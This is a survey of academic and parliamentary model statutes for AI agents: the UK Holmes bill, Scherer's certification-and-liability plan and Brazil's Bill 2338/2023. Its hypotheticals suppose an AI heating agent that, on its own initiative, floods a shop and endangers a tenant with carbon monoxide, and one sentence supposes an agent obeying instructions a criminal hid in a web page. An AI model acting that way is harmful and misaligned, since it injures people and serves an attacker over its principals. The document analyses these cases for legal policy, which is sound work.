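# Model Statutes for Advanced AI Agents Drafted by Academic Researchers

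## What a model statute is and how one reaches a parliament

A model statute is a complete or nearly complete legislative text written for lawmakers to adopt or adapt. Since 2016, academics in several countries have written such texts, or detailed plans for them, to govern artificial intelligence. Few were written only for AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal by choosing and taking actions with little human direction, but many of their clauses would still apply to agents.

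A model statute has no official standing. Anyone can write one, but it becomes a bill only when a government or a member of a legislature introduces it. A statutory blueprint is less complete than a model statute. It specifies the definitions, duties and sanctions, but someone still has to write the numbered clauses. This takes substantial work because many disagreements surface only when a drafter has to choose between "must" and "may" or state who pays.

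Bills differ by who introduces them. In the UK, a minister introduces a government bill, which has the support of civil servants and professional drafters and usually a majority to pass it. A private member's bill comes from an MP or peer who is not a minister, and most such bills fail, as Brown (2023) notes in *Private Members' Bill on Artificial Intelligence Introduced in House of Lords*. The two are easy to confuse. For example, *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Act 2024*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, describes a private member's bill as a proposal of the UK government, which has never backed it.

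### Why an agent strains the law

Suppose the landlord of a small block of flats tells an AI agent to keep the building warm and lower the gas bill. The agent reads the weather forecast and the tenants' messages, changes the boiler's schedule, signs up for a cheaper tariff and books the plumber. One January night it turns off the heating in two empty flats. The pipes freeze and burst, and the water ruins the stock of the ground-floor shop.

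Most legal rules depend on who decided something and what that person knew, intended or should have foreseen. Here the landlord (the deployer, who uses the system in his own activity) chose a goal, and the company that built the agent (the developer) chose how to train it. Neither chose to turn off those particular radiators, and perhaps neither could have predicted it. This problem does not arise with an ordinary thermostat, because somebody set the timetable. It is smaller when software recommends a timetable and waits for the landlord to approve it, since he makes the final decision.

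The tariff raises a different question, which lawyers call attribution: whose legal act is it when an agent accepts a contract?

Speed makes things worse, because human oversight achieves little if nobody has time to look. Many AI laws require such oversight, meaning that people must be able to monitor, correct or stop a system. In June 2026 Baroness Antrobus, a Labour peer, gave the House of Lords a military example, recorded in Hansard (2026). She said that US weapons hit a primary school in Iran because a target database was out of date, and that nobody could have checked the targeting system because it was making 1,000 decisions an hour.

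Responsibility for an agent's behaviour also tends to fall on people who did not design it. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of both Houses, observed in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* that UK law applies to AI mainly at the point of deployment, which leaves responsibility with users rather than designers. In the flooded building, the user is the landlord, who may understand the agent least.

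### Five legal tools and one burst pipe

Legislators can step in before the flood or after it. Licensing forbids an activity until an authority permits it. Under a licensing rule, the developer could not sell the heating agent, or the landlord could not switch it on, until an official had examined and approved it. Registration only requires the developer or landlord to enter the agent in an official record, and nobody judges beforehand whether it is safe. The pipes may still burst, but the shopkeeper can find out whose agent it was.

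The other tools decide who pays afterwards. Under negligence, the shopkeeper recovers her loss only if she proves that the landlord or the developer failed to take reasonable care. For example, the landlord might have ignored a frost warning, or the developer might never have tested the agent in freezing weather. This is hard for her to prove because the evidence is probably in the developer's files. Under presumed fault, the defendant pays unless it proves that it took due care, so the developer has to produce its test records. Under strict liability, she only has to show that the agent's action caused the damage, and the defendant pays however careful it was.

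These liability rules differ most when everyone took reasonable care and the agent still did something nobody foresaw, which is the case that worries people about agents. The shopkeeper bears that loss under negligence, and also under presumed fault if the defendant kept good records. Only strict liability moves it to somebody else, and the statute must then specify whether that is the developer, the deployer or both. A legislature can also combine the tools, for instance by licensing a few dangerous systems, registering the rest and applying one liability rule to all of them.

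### The parts of a statute, on a short example

The bill that the database mislabelled is the UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]*, which Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer and not an academic, introduced in November 2023. It is a convenient example because it has only nine clauses on five pages, so it is easy to see which of the usual parts of an AI statute it contains and which it lacks.

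*Scope and definitions* settle what the law covers. This is hard for AI because a list of techniques goes out of date quickly. In *Legislatures and Legislation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Bar-Siman-Tov (2025) recounts that the European Commission's original proposal for the EU AI Act listed the techniques it covered but omitted generative AI, which policymakers had not yet noticed. The final Act instead describes what a system does, and includes the phrase "varying levels of autonomy". Clause 7 of the Holmes bill also defines AI by function, as technology that enables the programming or training of a device or software to perceive environments, interpret data and make "recommendations, predictions or decisions" towards an objective. The heating agent does all of this and would presumably be covered, although an overly literal reading could limit the definition to the tools for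 training a system and exclude the trained system. The definition does not include autonomy, so it treats a spam filter the same as an agent with access to a bank account.

*Duties* set out who must do what. Clause 4 would require every business that develops, deploys or uses AI to have an AI officer, who must ensure its "safe, ethical, unbiased and non-discriminatory use". Small firms are not exempt, so the landlord would have to appoint an officer, quite possibly himself. Clause 5 would make anyone involved in training AI give the regulator a record of all the third-party data used. Suppliers would have to give customers warnings and labels, and businesses would have to allow accredited auditors to inspect them. No clause requires that a person be able to stop an agent. Clause 2 lists safety and accountability among its principles, but the duty to "have regard" to them falls on the regulator.

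The *regulator* would be an AI Authority with eleven functions. Most involve coordination: making sure that existing regulators take account of AI, looking for gaps between them, watching for risks across the economy, and accrediting the auditors. None lets the Authority inspect the heating agent or order it switched off.

The bill covers *enforcement* in one sentence of clause 8, which says later regulations "may create offences and require payment of fees, penalties and fines". The bill itself creates no offences and specifies no sums of money. Its only reference to *liability* is the word "redress" in the list of principles, so the shopkeeper would sue under existing law. The bill also creates no general licence or register. The closest provision applies to regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials with real customers. A firm that wants to test an already regulated activity in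 a sandbox must first have the relevant regulator's authorisation or registration.

Finally, *powers to make later rules* appear in almost every part of the bill. Clause 1 requires the Secretary of State to create the AI Authority by regulations, but sets no deadline. The duties in clauses 4 and 5 would also take effect only through regulations. If Parliament had passed the bill as it stood, the main change for businesses the next day would have been an amendment to the Companies Act, adding AI to what certain companies must cover in their annual reports.

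### What delegation gains and what it costs

British lawyers call a text of this kind a framework or skeleton bill, because it grants powers instead of setting policy. The Holmes bill includes several Henry VIII powers, which let ministers alter an Act of Parliament by regulations. The House of Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee's *4th Report of Session 2023–24* (2023) pointed out that ministers could rewrite all eleven functions of the AI Authority and all fourteen regulatory principles, or dissolve the Authority.

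There is a decent case for writing a law this way. AI changes faster than parliaments legislate, and the EU's near miss with generative AI shows the risk of fixing details too early. The Hansard Society is generally hostile to such bills, but its *Framework legislation and Henry VIII powers* (2025) names AI among the fields where they may occasionally be necessary. It cites the Lords committee's acceptance in 2018 of broad powers over charging points for electric vehicles, when nobody yet knew what rules the technology would need. In *UK AI Regulation Bill* (2023), the Canadian technology lawyer Sookman calls Holmes's text a "model agile law", largely because both Houses would have to approve the most important regulations. A private member also has no departmental staff or official drafters, as the Lords committee acknowledged, so a skeleton bill may be all that one peer can write.

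The drawback is that Parliament votes before it knows what the law will be. In *The Legislative Process* (2018), the House of Lords Constitution Committee said that governments had taken to using delegated powers to create public bodies and criminal offences, which it called "constitutionally unacceptable". The Holmes bill provides for both. The vote that Sookman praises also gives Parliament only limited control because, as the Hansard Society explains, Parliament can approve or reject regulations but cannot amend them. Regulations on AI officers or training data that carried no fees or penalties would need no vote and would stand unless either House annulled them.

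Powers also remain after the ministers who asked for them have left office. In the June 2026 debate Lord Tarassenko, an Oxford engineer, warned that a future government could shut down the state unit that tests AI models, the AI Security Institute, overnight. He wanted a statute to protect it. In the same speech, according to Hansard, he was ready to use Henry VIII powers so that ministers could act quickly on the institute's advice about AI designed by other AI. These two aims conflict. Under the Holmes bill, for example, a minister could abolish the AI Authority without a new Act after consulting whomever he thought appropriate and winning a vote in each House.

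One test the Hansard Society proposes is whether a bill contains an initial set of provisions together with a power to update them. Holmes's draft does reasonably well by that test on principles and functions, which it sets out, but badly on the regulator's powers and the penalties, which matter most if an agent has to be stopped.

### Routes to a legislature

A draft gets furthest toward becoming law when the legislature has asked for it. In Brazil, a commission of jurists wrote an AI bill for the Senate, which approved Bill 2338/2023 in December 2024, according to the Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025). In June 2026 Baroness Harding, a Conservative peer, urged the British government to do something similar, citing the Warnock committee, which worked through the ethics of human embryology before Parliament legislated. But commissions are slow. The Warnock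 committee reported in 1984, and the Act followed in 1990. Lord Harper, also a Conservative, warned in the debate that Parliament should not still be discussing an AI law in seven years' time.

A state can also fund the research and leave the drafting to the researchers. Chinese scholars have published two drafts of a national AI law, and Ukraine has a model act by Oleksii Kostenko, a senior researcher at a state institute of the National Academy of Legal Sciences. *AI Law Model for Ethical Legislation* (Kostenko, 2025) presents the act with commentary, partly to warn Ukraine against copying foreign laws uncritically. The institute recommended the book for publication in September 2025, an academic endorsement that does not bind legislators. Its structure is the opposite of the Holmes bill's, with 65 chapters ranging from risk levels to a "right to non-algorithmic existence" and the "digital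 citizenship of artificial intelligence". Chapters 8, 12 and 19 each set out a principle of transparency. A parliamentary drafter would have to merge them, because courts would otherwise look for a difference in meaning.

More often, academics publish an article and then take its argument to legislators in person. The Inter-Parliamentary Union lists, among other forums, a cross-party group in Canada that brings members together with experts and a committee in Chile that revised an AI bill in sessions with academic specialists. The Chilean committee strengthened the provisions on privacy and data governance and redefined the bill's risk categories. Academics who work this way tend to influence legislation through amendments to someone else's text, so their own drafts may leave few traces even when legislators adopt the ideas.

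The remaining route is to find a member willing to introduce the draft. ASEAN Parliamentarians for Human Rights' *[MODEL LEGISLATION] AI & Human Rights* (2026) comes from a network of Southeast Asian legislators, who could introduce it themselves. They took technical advice from civil-society groups and money from a Canadian government fund, and they offer the articles as ready-made clauses for national bills. The draft bans practices such as social scoring and predictive policing, requires rights assessments for high-risk systems, and provides for an oversight body, liability and penalties. Most of these provisions would apply to an agent because of how someone used it, regardless of how independent it was.

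Finding a sponsor is easy, but in Britain it rarely leads to a law. Lord Tarassenko proposed a bill to put the AI Security Institute on a statutory footing, but he was unlucky in the ballot that sets the order of private members' bills. Holmes's bill came up near the top of the ballot and reached its third reading in the Lords on 10 May 2024, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]*. He writes in Computer Weekly's *Our data, our decisions, our AI future* that it was about to go to the Commons when the general election stopped it. He introduced the same text again in March 2025. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL] 2024-26* lists no stage after that first reading. According to the same page, a private member's bill from the Lords goes no further unless it gets through its second reading in the Commons without debate,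 so in practice a single objecting MP can block it.

The government that took office in 2024 had promised its own legislation on the most powerful AI models. None had appeared by June 2026, when Lord Harper asked the minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, why. She replied that AI is a general-purpose technology and that existing regulators, who know their own sectors, should deal with it at the point of use.

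## Scherer's Artificial Intelligence Development Act: certification in exchange for limited liability

Scherer (2016), a practising lawyer, proposed one of the earliest detailed plans for an AI statute in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, published in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology. His Artificial Intelligence Development Act would create a US agency to certify AI systems as safe. Certification would be voluntary, and the agency could not ban anything. Someone hurt by a certified system would have to prove negligence, while everyone who had developed, sold or operated an uncertified system would be strictly liable if it hurt someone. Scherer (2015) called this "differential tort liability" (tort is the law of compensation for wrongs) in the abstract of the article, which he first posted online as a draft in May 2015.

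The act takes up about five of the article's 48 pages and has no numbered clauses, so it is at most a statutory blueprint. It is also incomplete, because it leaves the definition of AI to the agency. Scherer offered it as the start of a conversation.

### Why AI is hard to regulate

Scherer expects AI to cause trouble both for rules that apply before harm happens and for those that apply afterwards.

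To act before harm occurs, a regulator has to find the people doing the work. Nuclear plants and chemical works were expensive and visible, so officials knew who ran them and where. AI development can be discreet, because a programmer needs little more than a computer and an internet connection. It can also be diffuse, with contributors in several countries who have no contract with one another. Scherer's example is scikit-learn, a free machine-learning library that nine people changed nineteen times on one day in April 2015. Developers then combine such components into products that the original programmers may never have imagined. The result is often opaque too, because companies often keep a component's code secret, whereas mechanics understand how a car's roughly 30,000 parts fit together. If one country regulates too heavily, firms can move the work abroad.

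Responding to harm after it occurs is difficult because AI systems do things that nobody foresaw. Scherer describes C-Path, a program that learned to predict how breast cancer patients would fare. It found that the tissue around a tumour was a better guide than the cancer cells, which contradicted prevailing medical opinion. Designers want such surprises, so they build systems that can produce them. But when a surprise is harmful, a court might decide that the system's experiences after its release were a "superseding cause", a later event that relieves the designer of liability, and the victim could then have nobody to sue.

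People may also lose control of a system. Scherer distinguishes a loss of local control, where the people legally responsible for a system can no longer direct it, from a loss of general control, where no human can. Either could result from a malfunction, a security breach, flawed programming or the system's speed. Trading programs already bought and sold shares too quickly for anyone to intervene, and their interaction disrupted the stock market in the "flash crash" of 2010, though those trades could at least be reversed in theory.

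Scherer still thought regulation could work, mainly because large companies were coming to dominate the field. Google had paid $500 million for the AI company DeepMind in January 2014. If the most powerful systems require that much money, regulators will be able to identify the companies building them.

### Legislature, agency and courts

Scherer divides the work according to what each institution does well. Legislators answer to voters, so they should decide how much risk the public must accept and whether people should ever hand certain military or police functions to machines. But they know little about the technology and learn about it largely from lobbyists and short committee hearings. They should therefore set the act's purposes and delegate the rest. Congress would still have to approve any definition of AI that the agency adopted, because otherwise the agency could extend its own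 jurisdiction.

The agency would have specialist staff and some independence from electoral politics, and it could set standards before anyone was hurt. Scherer concedes that companies can outbid a regulator for the few people who understand a new technology, and that experts on current AI may misjudge future systems.

Courts are good at establishing what happened in one case but worse at judging a whole technology, partly because they see only the cases that went wrong and partly because each side hires its own experts. Under the act, courts would therefore decide whether the system in front of them matched a certified design and who had to pay, but not whether that type of system was safe enough.

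### How a system gets its certificate

A developer would first test its system under the agency's rules and would be exempt from strict liability during testing. It would then give the agency the complete source code, the test results and anything else relevant to safety, and the agency would run its own tests. Published standards would cover matters such as the risk of physical harm, the system's goals and the means of keeping it under human control. The agency could limit a certificate to particular settings or require particular safety procedures.

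These provisions would cover AI agents, though Scherer did not write them specifically for agents. He considered defining AI by its pursuit of goals, as a leading textbook does, but rejected the idea because "goal" is as hard to define as "intelligence". Even a stamping machine arguably has a goal. His working definition, which he admits is circular, is a machine that can do tasks that would require intelligence in a human. This definition covers chess programs as well as agents with bank accounts.

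Testing would be especially awkward for agents. Scherer wants it to take place in a closed environment, and suggests that the rules might forbid the use of networked computers or robots that can handle physical objects. These limits are prudent, but agents are built to act on the outside world, and a developer can learn only a limited amount about one without testing it on real websites or physical equipment. A developer who runs such tests in breach of the rules loses the exemption.

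It is also unclear whether strict liability would apply to an agent that a company runs only on its own premises or gives away. One passage applies strict liability to uncertified programs offered for commercial sale or use, while another applies it to companies that develop, sell or operate AI without a certificate. The second wording clearly covers both kinds of agent, but the first may not. Systems already in commercial operation twelve months before the act passed would be presumptively exempt, although the agency could set up a separate review for dangerous ones. The act has no rule on attribution, so it would not settle whether a contract made by an agent binds its user.

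### A $10 million injury

In a more serious, American version of the landlord example, the heating agent closes the vents while the boiler runs because it has learned that this saves gas. Carbon monoxide builds up overnight, and a tenant suffers brain damage that will cost $10 million in care and lost earnings. She could sue the developer, the distributor that sold the agent, or the landlord who used it.

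A person injured by a certified agent must prove that its designer, manufacturer or operator was negligent. If the agent was uncertified, she must prove only that it injured her and how much the injury cost. She can then collect the full amount from any of the three, because their liability is joint and several, and whoever pays has to pursue the others for their shares.

The certified route includes a safety net. The agency would run a fund, paid for by its fees or by Congress, for victims who win a negligence case against firms that cannot pay. The tenant would receive the following:

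| Circumstances | Certified agent | Uncertified agent |
|---|---|---|
| All three were careful and can pay | Nothing | $10 million from any of them |
| The developer was negligent; all three can pay | $10 million from the developer | $10 million from any of them |
| The developer was negligent; all three are insolvent and only the developer has anything left, $1 million | $1 million from the developer and $9 million from the fund | $1 million |
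| The developer was negligent and has only $1 million; the other two were careful and can pay | $1 million | $10 million, mostly from the distributor or the landlord |

The result in the last row looks unintended. Under Scherer's wording, the fund pays only when every private entity involved in developing or operating the system is insolvent. A solvent landlord who did nothing wrong would therefore block the tenant's claim on the fund, even though he owes her nothing. Someone drafting the actual statute from this blueprint would presumably fix this.

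The outcome in the first row is deliberate. When everyone took care, the certificate moves the entire loss from the firms to the tenant. One argument for this is that the developer has submitted to inspection, and a firm that must pay for every unforeseen harm may not build useful systems. But the fund could have covered these victims too, and Scherer reserves it for people who can prove negligence.

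Even if the agent were uncertified, the tenant could lose on causation. The developer might argue that the agent learned to close the vents from its experience in the landlord's building, and that this experience was the superseding cause. Scherer warns about that argument, but his act does not rule it out. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, rules it out in its model bill on catastrophic harm, which allows no defence that an AI model acted autonomously or unexpectedly.

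### Certifying an agent that changes

Scherer expected certified systems to change and gave the agency a quick procedure for approving new versions, perhaps modelled on the one for generic drugs. A developer could lose its limited liability if it let distributors modify the system. If the parties disputed whether a system still matched its certified version, a judge would hold a pretrial hearing to find the point at which it departed from that version. Defendants responsible for the system up to that point would keep their limited liability, and those responsible after it would be strictly liable.

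This works well if a person makes the change. If the distributor removes a limit on how long the boiler can run, the hearing identifies the distributor and the developer keeps its protection. But a learning agent may change a little every night without anybody touching it. If learning counts as a departure from the certified version, the certificate is worthless within days, and if it does not, the certificate covers behaviour that the agency never tested. Scherer does not choose between these readings. He also does not mention a power to withdraw a certificate when an agent turns out badly, although the agency could probably create one by rule. The agency would have to publish a report whenever somebody won a negligence case over a certified design.

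Danaher (2015) made a broader version of this objection to the draft in a blog post, *Is Anyone Competent to Regulate Artificial Intelligence?* He asked how an agency could certify a system as safe if the system's own designers cannot anticipate what it will do. He found this ironic because Scherer himself had explained the problem so well. Scherer's final article, published the following spring, does not address the question.

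The objection does not rule out all certification, because the agency could certify the limits on an agent without predicting its behaviour. For the heating agent, it could require a separate device that keeps the vents open whenever the boiler is on, and test that device thoroughly. The agency's power under Scherer's act to attach safety procedures to a certificate would allow this. This approach is much harder for a general-purpose agent with a browser and a credit card, because nobody can list everything that would need a safeguard. The agency's tests of such an agent reveal least about the harms nobody has thought of, yet the certificate removes the developer's liability for those harms.

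### A developer that cannot pay

A developer's incentive to apply for a certificate depends on how much money it has to lose. For example, an agent might have a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $10 million injury, with the developer negligent in one case in five. Leaving aside other defendants, a developer rich enough to pay in full would expect to pay $10,000 a year without a certificate and $2,000 with one, so it should be willing to spend up to $8,000 a year on certification. A developer with only $1 million cannot lose more than that, so its expected costs are $1,000 and $200. Certification is worth only $800 a year to it, although its agent is just as dangerous.

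Joint and several liability partly corrects this. A distributor with money would not want to pay for a poor developer's mistakes, so it might refuse to stock the agent without a certificate. Scherer expected distributors, sellers and operators to examine uncertified systems closely for this reason. The pressure to certify disappears if the developer sells directly to customers, quite possibly including the landlord, who are also poor or don't know they are taking on the risk.

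Danaher doubted that the pressure would reach loose networks of developers. In the IEET copy of his post, he guessed that Scherer meant joint liability to cover them, but pointed out that this assumes they want to produce something like a consumer product. People who release code for other reasons have no sales to protect. He concluded that the system would probably be better than nothing, but that anyone worried about an existential threat from AI would expect little from it.

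No developer could pay for the harm from a catastrophe. Scherer accepts that if AI does pose a catastrophic risk, compulsory approval like that required for new drugs might be necessary. He also mentions compulsory insurance as an alternative to his act. Insurance would deal better than his own scheme with developers who have few assets, because they would pay for the risk in advance through premiums, whatever they own. Insurers would still have to price the risk of an agent whose behavior nobody can predict.

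### What became of the proposal

No legislature appears to have taken up the act. Some American policy writers wanted far less intervention. Thierer, Castillo O'Sullivan and Russell (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy*, recommended "permissionless innovation", which allows new AI unless somebody makes a compelling case that it will do serious harm. The act's strict liability for every uncertified system reflects the opposite presumption. Lawmakers who wanted to intervene mostly chose other tools. Kaminski (2023), in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, describes how the United States and the EU turned to risk regulation, and finds this unsurprising because AI arguably strains the traditional liability model.

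Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose an alternative to a specialist public agency. They argue that public regulators lack the necessary technical knowledge, and would have governments require AI companies to buy regulatory services from private regulators. A Californian bill, SB 813, combined private certifiers with a bargain close to Scherer's. As the law firm Pillsbury described the bill in April 2025, developers certified by private organisations would receive legal protection, and the certifiers could decertify systems that no longer complied. Nothing indicates that the bill's drafters took the idea from Scherer.

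## Brazil: a bill written by a commission of jurists for the Senate

Unlike Scherer's plan, Brazil's draft began with a request from the legislature. On 17 February 2022 Rodrigo Pacheco, the president of the Senate, appointed a commission of eighteen jurists to write a text that could replace three AI bills already before the Senate. The commission delivered a complete model statute within ten months, and Pacheco introduced it in 2023 as Bill 2338/2023. The Senate passed an amended version in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, which has yet to vote on it.

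### How the commission worked

Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired the commission. Laura Schertel Mendes, a law professor, was its rapporteur, the member in charge of the text. The members came from universities, legal practice and public service, according to the minutes of their first meeting, Senado Federal's *Ata da 1ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022). Danilo Doneda, a member who had helped write Brazil's data protection law, led one of the drafting groups. He died a few days before the commission submitted its report.

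Pacheco first gave the commission 120 days and later added another 120. Cueva said at the handover, as recorded in Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022), that it held twelve panels of public hearings over four days in April and May and a two-day international seminar in June. More than seventy experts spoke at these events, and the commission also received 102 written submissions. Senate staff surveyed AI regulation in more than thirty OECD countries. Five subgroups then drafted the chapters. The final report, Senado Federal (2022), is over 900 pages long, but the draft and the reasons for it fill only about fifty.

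Cueva said the members had argued intensely in internal meetings and spoken very little in public ones. When they met on 1 December 2022 to adopt the report, nobody objected or proposed a change, and the meeting ended within 49 minutes. Mendes said they had not imagined reaching unanimity. Keeping the subject narrow probably helped. According to the Senado Federal transcript of that meeting, Juliano Maranhão, another member, said the text dealt only with relations between developers, deployers, users and the people affected. It left the effects on jobs and the environment to later laws.

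The timing was unlucky, because OpenAI had released ChatGPT the day before.

### Risk classes and a regulator with powers

Pacheco (2023), in *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023*, presents the bill as the commission's final text. The bill's main definitions, bans and liability rule closely match those that Mendes read out at the December meeting. Its term "agentes de inteligência artificial" refers to the people and companies that develop or deploy AI, not to AI agents.

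The draft sorts AI systems by what people use them for. Mendes said that every current proposal graded systems by risk. The draft's classes resemble those in the EU AI Act, which was then still a proposal. The draft bans the highest class, "excessive risk", which covers three kinds of system: those that use subliminal techniques to make people harm themselves, those that exploit the weaknesses of groups such as children for the same purpose, and government systems that score citizens on their social behaviour. Police could use live facial recognition in public places only under a separate federal law and with a judge's permission.

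The next tier down covers fourteen high-risk uses, including recruitment, credit scoring, medical applications, autonomous vehicles that could injure people, and safety devices in water and electricity networks. The developer checks its own system against the list before release. Mendes thought this would be simple, since the developer only has to see whether the system is on it. The developer or deployer of a high-risk system must also assess its impact and send the assessment to the regulator, which publishes the conclusions in a database. This comes close to registration, but it is not licensing, because no official has to approve the result of the developer's check.

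The regulator can reclassify a system that a developer has placed in too low a risk category. After a public consultation, it can also add uses to the high-risk list if they meet at least one of nine criteria, which include the number of people affected, irreversible harm and opacity that makes a system hard to supervise. Autonomy is not one of the criteria, so the regulator could not classify a system as high-risk merely because it acts on its own. It would need another ground, such as damage a similar system had already caused.

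The draft lets the government choose the regulator. Mendes explained that the commission wanted one central authority to receive the impact assessments, update the list and check that companies complied. This authority would be much stronger than the one in Lord Holmes's bill. It could fine a company up to 2% of its group's Brazilian turnover, capped at R$50 million per infringement, and could suspend the development, supply or operation of a system, permanently if necessary. It could also take preventive measures before finishing an investigation if it had good reason to fear irreparable harm.

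### Rights and human oversight

People affected by an AI system would have the same basic rights whatever its risk class. They could find out in advance that they were dealing with one, and could ask for an explanation of a decision. The developer or deployer would have to provide the explanation for free within fifteen days, a deadline that could be extended once. If the decision had significant effects on them, they could contest it and ask for a person to review it. A deployer who proved that human review was impossible would have to reconsider the decision in another effective way and repair any damage.

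These rights help a person whose loan application was refused by a bank's system more than they help the shopkeeper below the burst pipe, who learns of the agent's decision when water comes through her ceiling.

Article 20 requires that the people supervising a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves oddly, override its output and shut it down. It also calls for them to be aware of the human tendency to trust machines too much. High-risk systems must keep automatic logs, which would help investigators reconstruct what an agent did. The article does not require logs or a way to shut down the system for low-risk agents.

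Article 11 is much stricter. It requires that people be meaningfully involved, and that a human make the final decision, when a system's decisions have effects that are irreversible or hard to reverse, or could endanger someone's life or physical safety. The article is in the chapter on rights, so it covers systems of every class. Read literally, it forbids AI agents from making such decisions alone.

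It is hard to see how Article 11 would work for autonomous vehicles. The draft lists them as high-risk, so companies that follow the rules may sell them. But braking for a pedestrian is a decision that could endanger life, and no human can approve every such decision. Courts would presumably read Article 11 more loosely for vehicles, perhaps by accepting a human decision about where and when the car may drive. Developers of agents that move money or control machinery would then ask for the same treatment.

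### Who pays

Article 27 begins with the general rule that a developer or deployer whose AI system causes damage must repair that damage in full, "regardless of the degree of autonomy of the system". This answers Scherer's worry that a developer could blame what its system learned after release. Commission member Filipe Medon said at the December meeting that the commission wanted to avoid "shields of immunity".

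The standard of liability then depends on the risk class:

| Situation | Rule in the commission's text |
|---|---|
| High-risk or excessive-risk system | Strict liability for developer and deployer, each according to its part in the damage |
| Any other system | Presumed fault for whoever caused the damage |
| Consumer claims, whatever the system | The Consumer Protection Code continues to apply, with strict and joint liability |

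In either class, a defendant is not liable if it proves that it did not release, use or profit from the system. It is also not liable if the damage was entirely the fault of the victim or a third party, or came from an external chance event. An agent's own surprising behaviour would presumably not count as external, though a lightning strike would. The third-party defence is harder to apply. If a criminal hides instructions in a web page and an agent obeys them, the developer will blame the criminal, but the victim can reply that the damage was not *entirely* the criminal's fault, because a better agent would have ignored the page.

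The strict rule's wording about each defendant's part in the damage could leave a victim without full compensation. Suppose an autonomous delivery vehicle injures a pedestrian, who needs R$10 million, and a court assigns 70% of the responsibility to the start-up that developed it and 30% to the delivery company. Consumer law aside, if each pays only its own share and the start-up has only R$1 million, the pedestrian receives R$4 million. Under Scherer's joint liability for uncertified systems, she could collect all R$10 million from the delivery company. Because the article promises full compensation, she could argue that the shares determine only what the defendants owe each other, but the draft doesn't settle the point.

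### When nobody decided

The landlord's heating agent fits the bill's definition of an AI system, which includes varying degrees of autonomy and outputs that influence the "virtual or real environment". It is not high-risk, since a boiler in one block of flats is not critical infrastructure. The developer and the landlord would therefore be presumed at fault, but the shopkeeper would still bear the loss if both proved due care. Under the commission's text, a victim can recover from parties who all took due care only if the use is on the high-risk list or consumer law applies.

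Article 11 might change that for the tenant poisoned by carbon monoxide. Closing the vents endangered her life, and no human made the final decision. A breach of the article would make it very hard for the landlord or developer to prove due care. They would answer that nobody knew the agent was making a life-or-death decision, because closing the vents looked like a way to save gas. Requiring human approval for dangerous decisions works only if somebody can recognise them in time.

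General-purpose agents do not fit the high-risk list well. The bill as filed mentions general-purpose AI in a single paragraph, which requires the developer to include in its preliminary assessment the purposes it has indicated for the system. An office agent advertised for ordering stationery and booking travel would not be high-risk. But the list covers what a system is used for, so if an employer asks the same agent to sort job applications, that use is high-risk. The duties on logs, testing and oversight then apply, along with strict liability. The employer may not notice the change, and the developer, who could have built in the logs, may not have expected the use.

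The draft gives no duties to a person who uses an agent at home for private purposes, because that person is not a deployer. It also has no rule for attributing an agent's acts to its user. Article 27 deals with damage, so whether the landlord is bound by the cheaper gas tariff that the agent accepted depends on ordinary contract law.

Developers and deployers of agents of every class must report serious incidents to the regulator, including risks to life and serious damage to property, whether or not a human made any of the decisions involved. The regulator can order them to reverse or limit the effects.

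### What the senators changed

The Senate gave the bill to a temporary committee created in August 2023 to examine the proposals connected with the jurists' report, as the committee's rapporteur, Senator Eduardo Gomes, records. Gomes had suggested the commission of jurists to Pacheco. The committee took almost sixteen months. The bill attracted nearly 200 amendments, according to the news site Brasil de Fato (2024). One attempt to vote on Gomes's text failed, which Brasil de Fato attributed to lobbying by technology companies and the National Confederation of Industry, and to resistance from the right.

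The version that went to the Chamber drops the commission's two liability standards and relies on the existing Civil Code and Consumer Protection Code. The Civil Code normally requires fault, but imposes strict liability for activities that are risky by nature. A pedestrian hit by an autonomous vehicle would therefore have to persuade a judge that operating one is such an activity, whereas the commission's list would have settled the point. The shopkeeper would lose the automatic presumption of fault. This is the most important change for agents because it leaves courts to decide which liability standard applies, which the commission had tried to settle in the bill.

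The later text did, however, add bans. The commission had treated systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime, including from personality traits, as high-risk but lawful. The later text prohibits predicting crimes from such traits, according to Brasil 247's *Regulamentação da IA deve ser votada na Câmara*. It also bans systems for producing child sexual abuse material, and autonomous weapons, which the text, as quoted by Vilela, describes as systems that select and attack targets "without human intervention". The weapons ban is the clearest new limit on what an agent may do alone, because it depends on the absence of a human decision, while the commission's three prohibitions depend on how a system manipulates or ranks people.

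Most of the public argument was about social media. A clause added after the bill was filed classified the systems that platforms use to recommend and distribute content as high-risk. Gazeta's *Senado aprova regras para uso da inteligência artificial* reports that, according to Gomes, the party groups agreed to remove the clause so that the bill could move forward. Google and Meta had resisted the bill, according to Brasil de Fato, but Gomes explained the removal only in terms of the votes he needed. Government and opposition also disagreed about passages requiring AI systems to respect the integrity of information and combat disinformation. Gomes cut some passages, and the committee approved the bill without a recorded vote on 5 December 2024.

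*Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024), by the data protection organisation Data Privacy Brasil, supported the final text for keeping a risk-based approach and balancing innovation with rights. It also criticised the text for retreating on workers' rights and on the protection from automation that the Brazilian constitution promises. The commission had deliberately left employment aside, so this was presumably a retreat from an intermediate version.

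The full Senate approved the bill on 10 December 2024. The bill still had the commission's structure, including its risk classes and duties for high-risk uses, but not its liability rule, which had been replaced in the political bargain.

### Stalled in the Chamber

The bill reached the Chamber on 17 March 2025, according to the Senate's online record, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*. The deputies set up a special committee, chaired by Luísa Canziani with Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur. They gathered evidence again, holding public hearings during 2025 and starting regional and international seminars that October, as Data Privacy Brasil (2025) notes in a study of the hearings.

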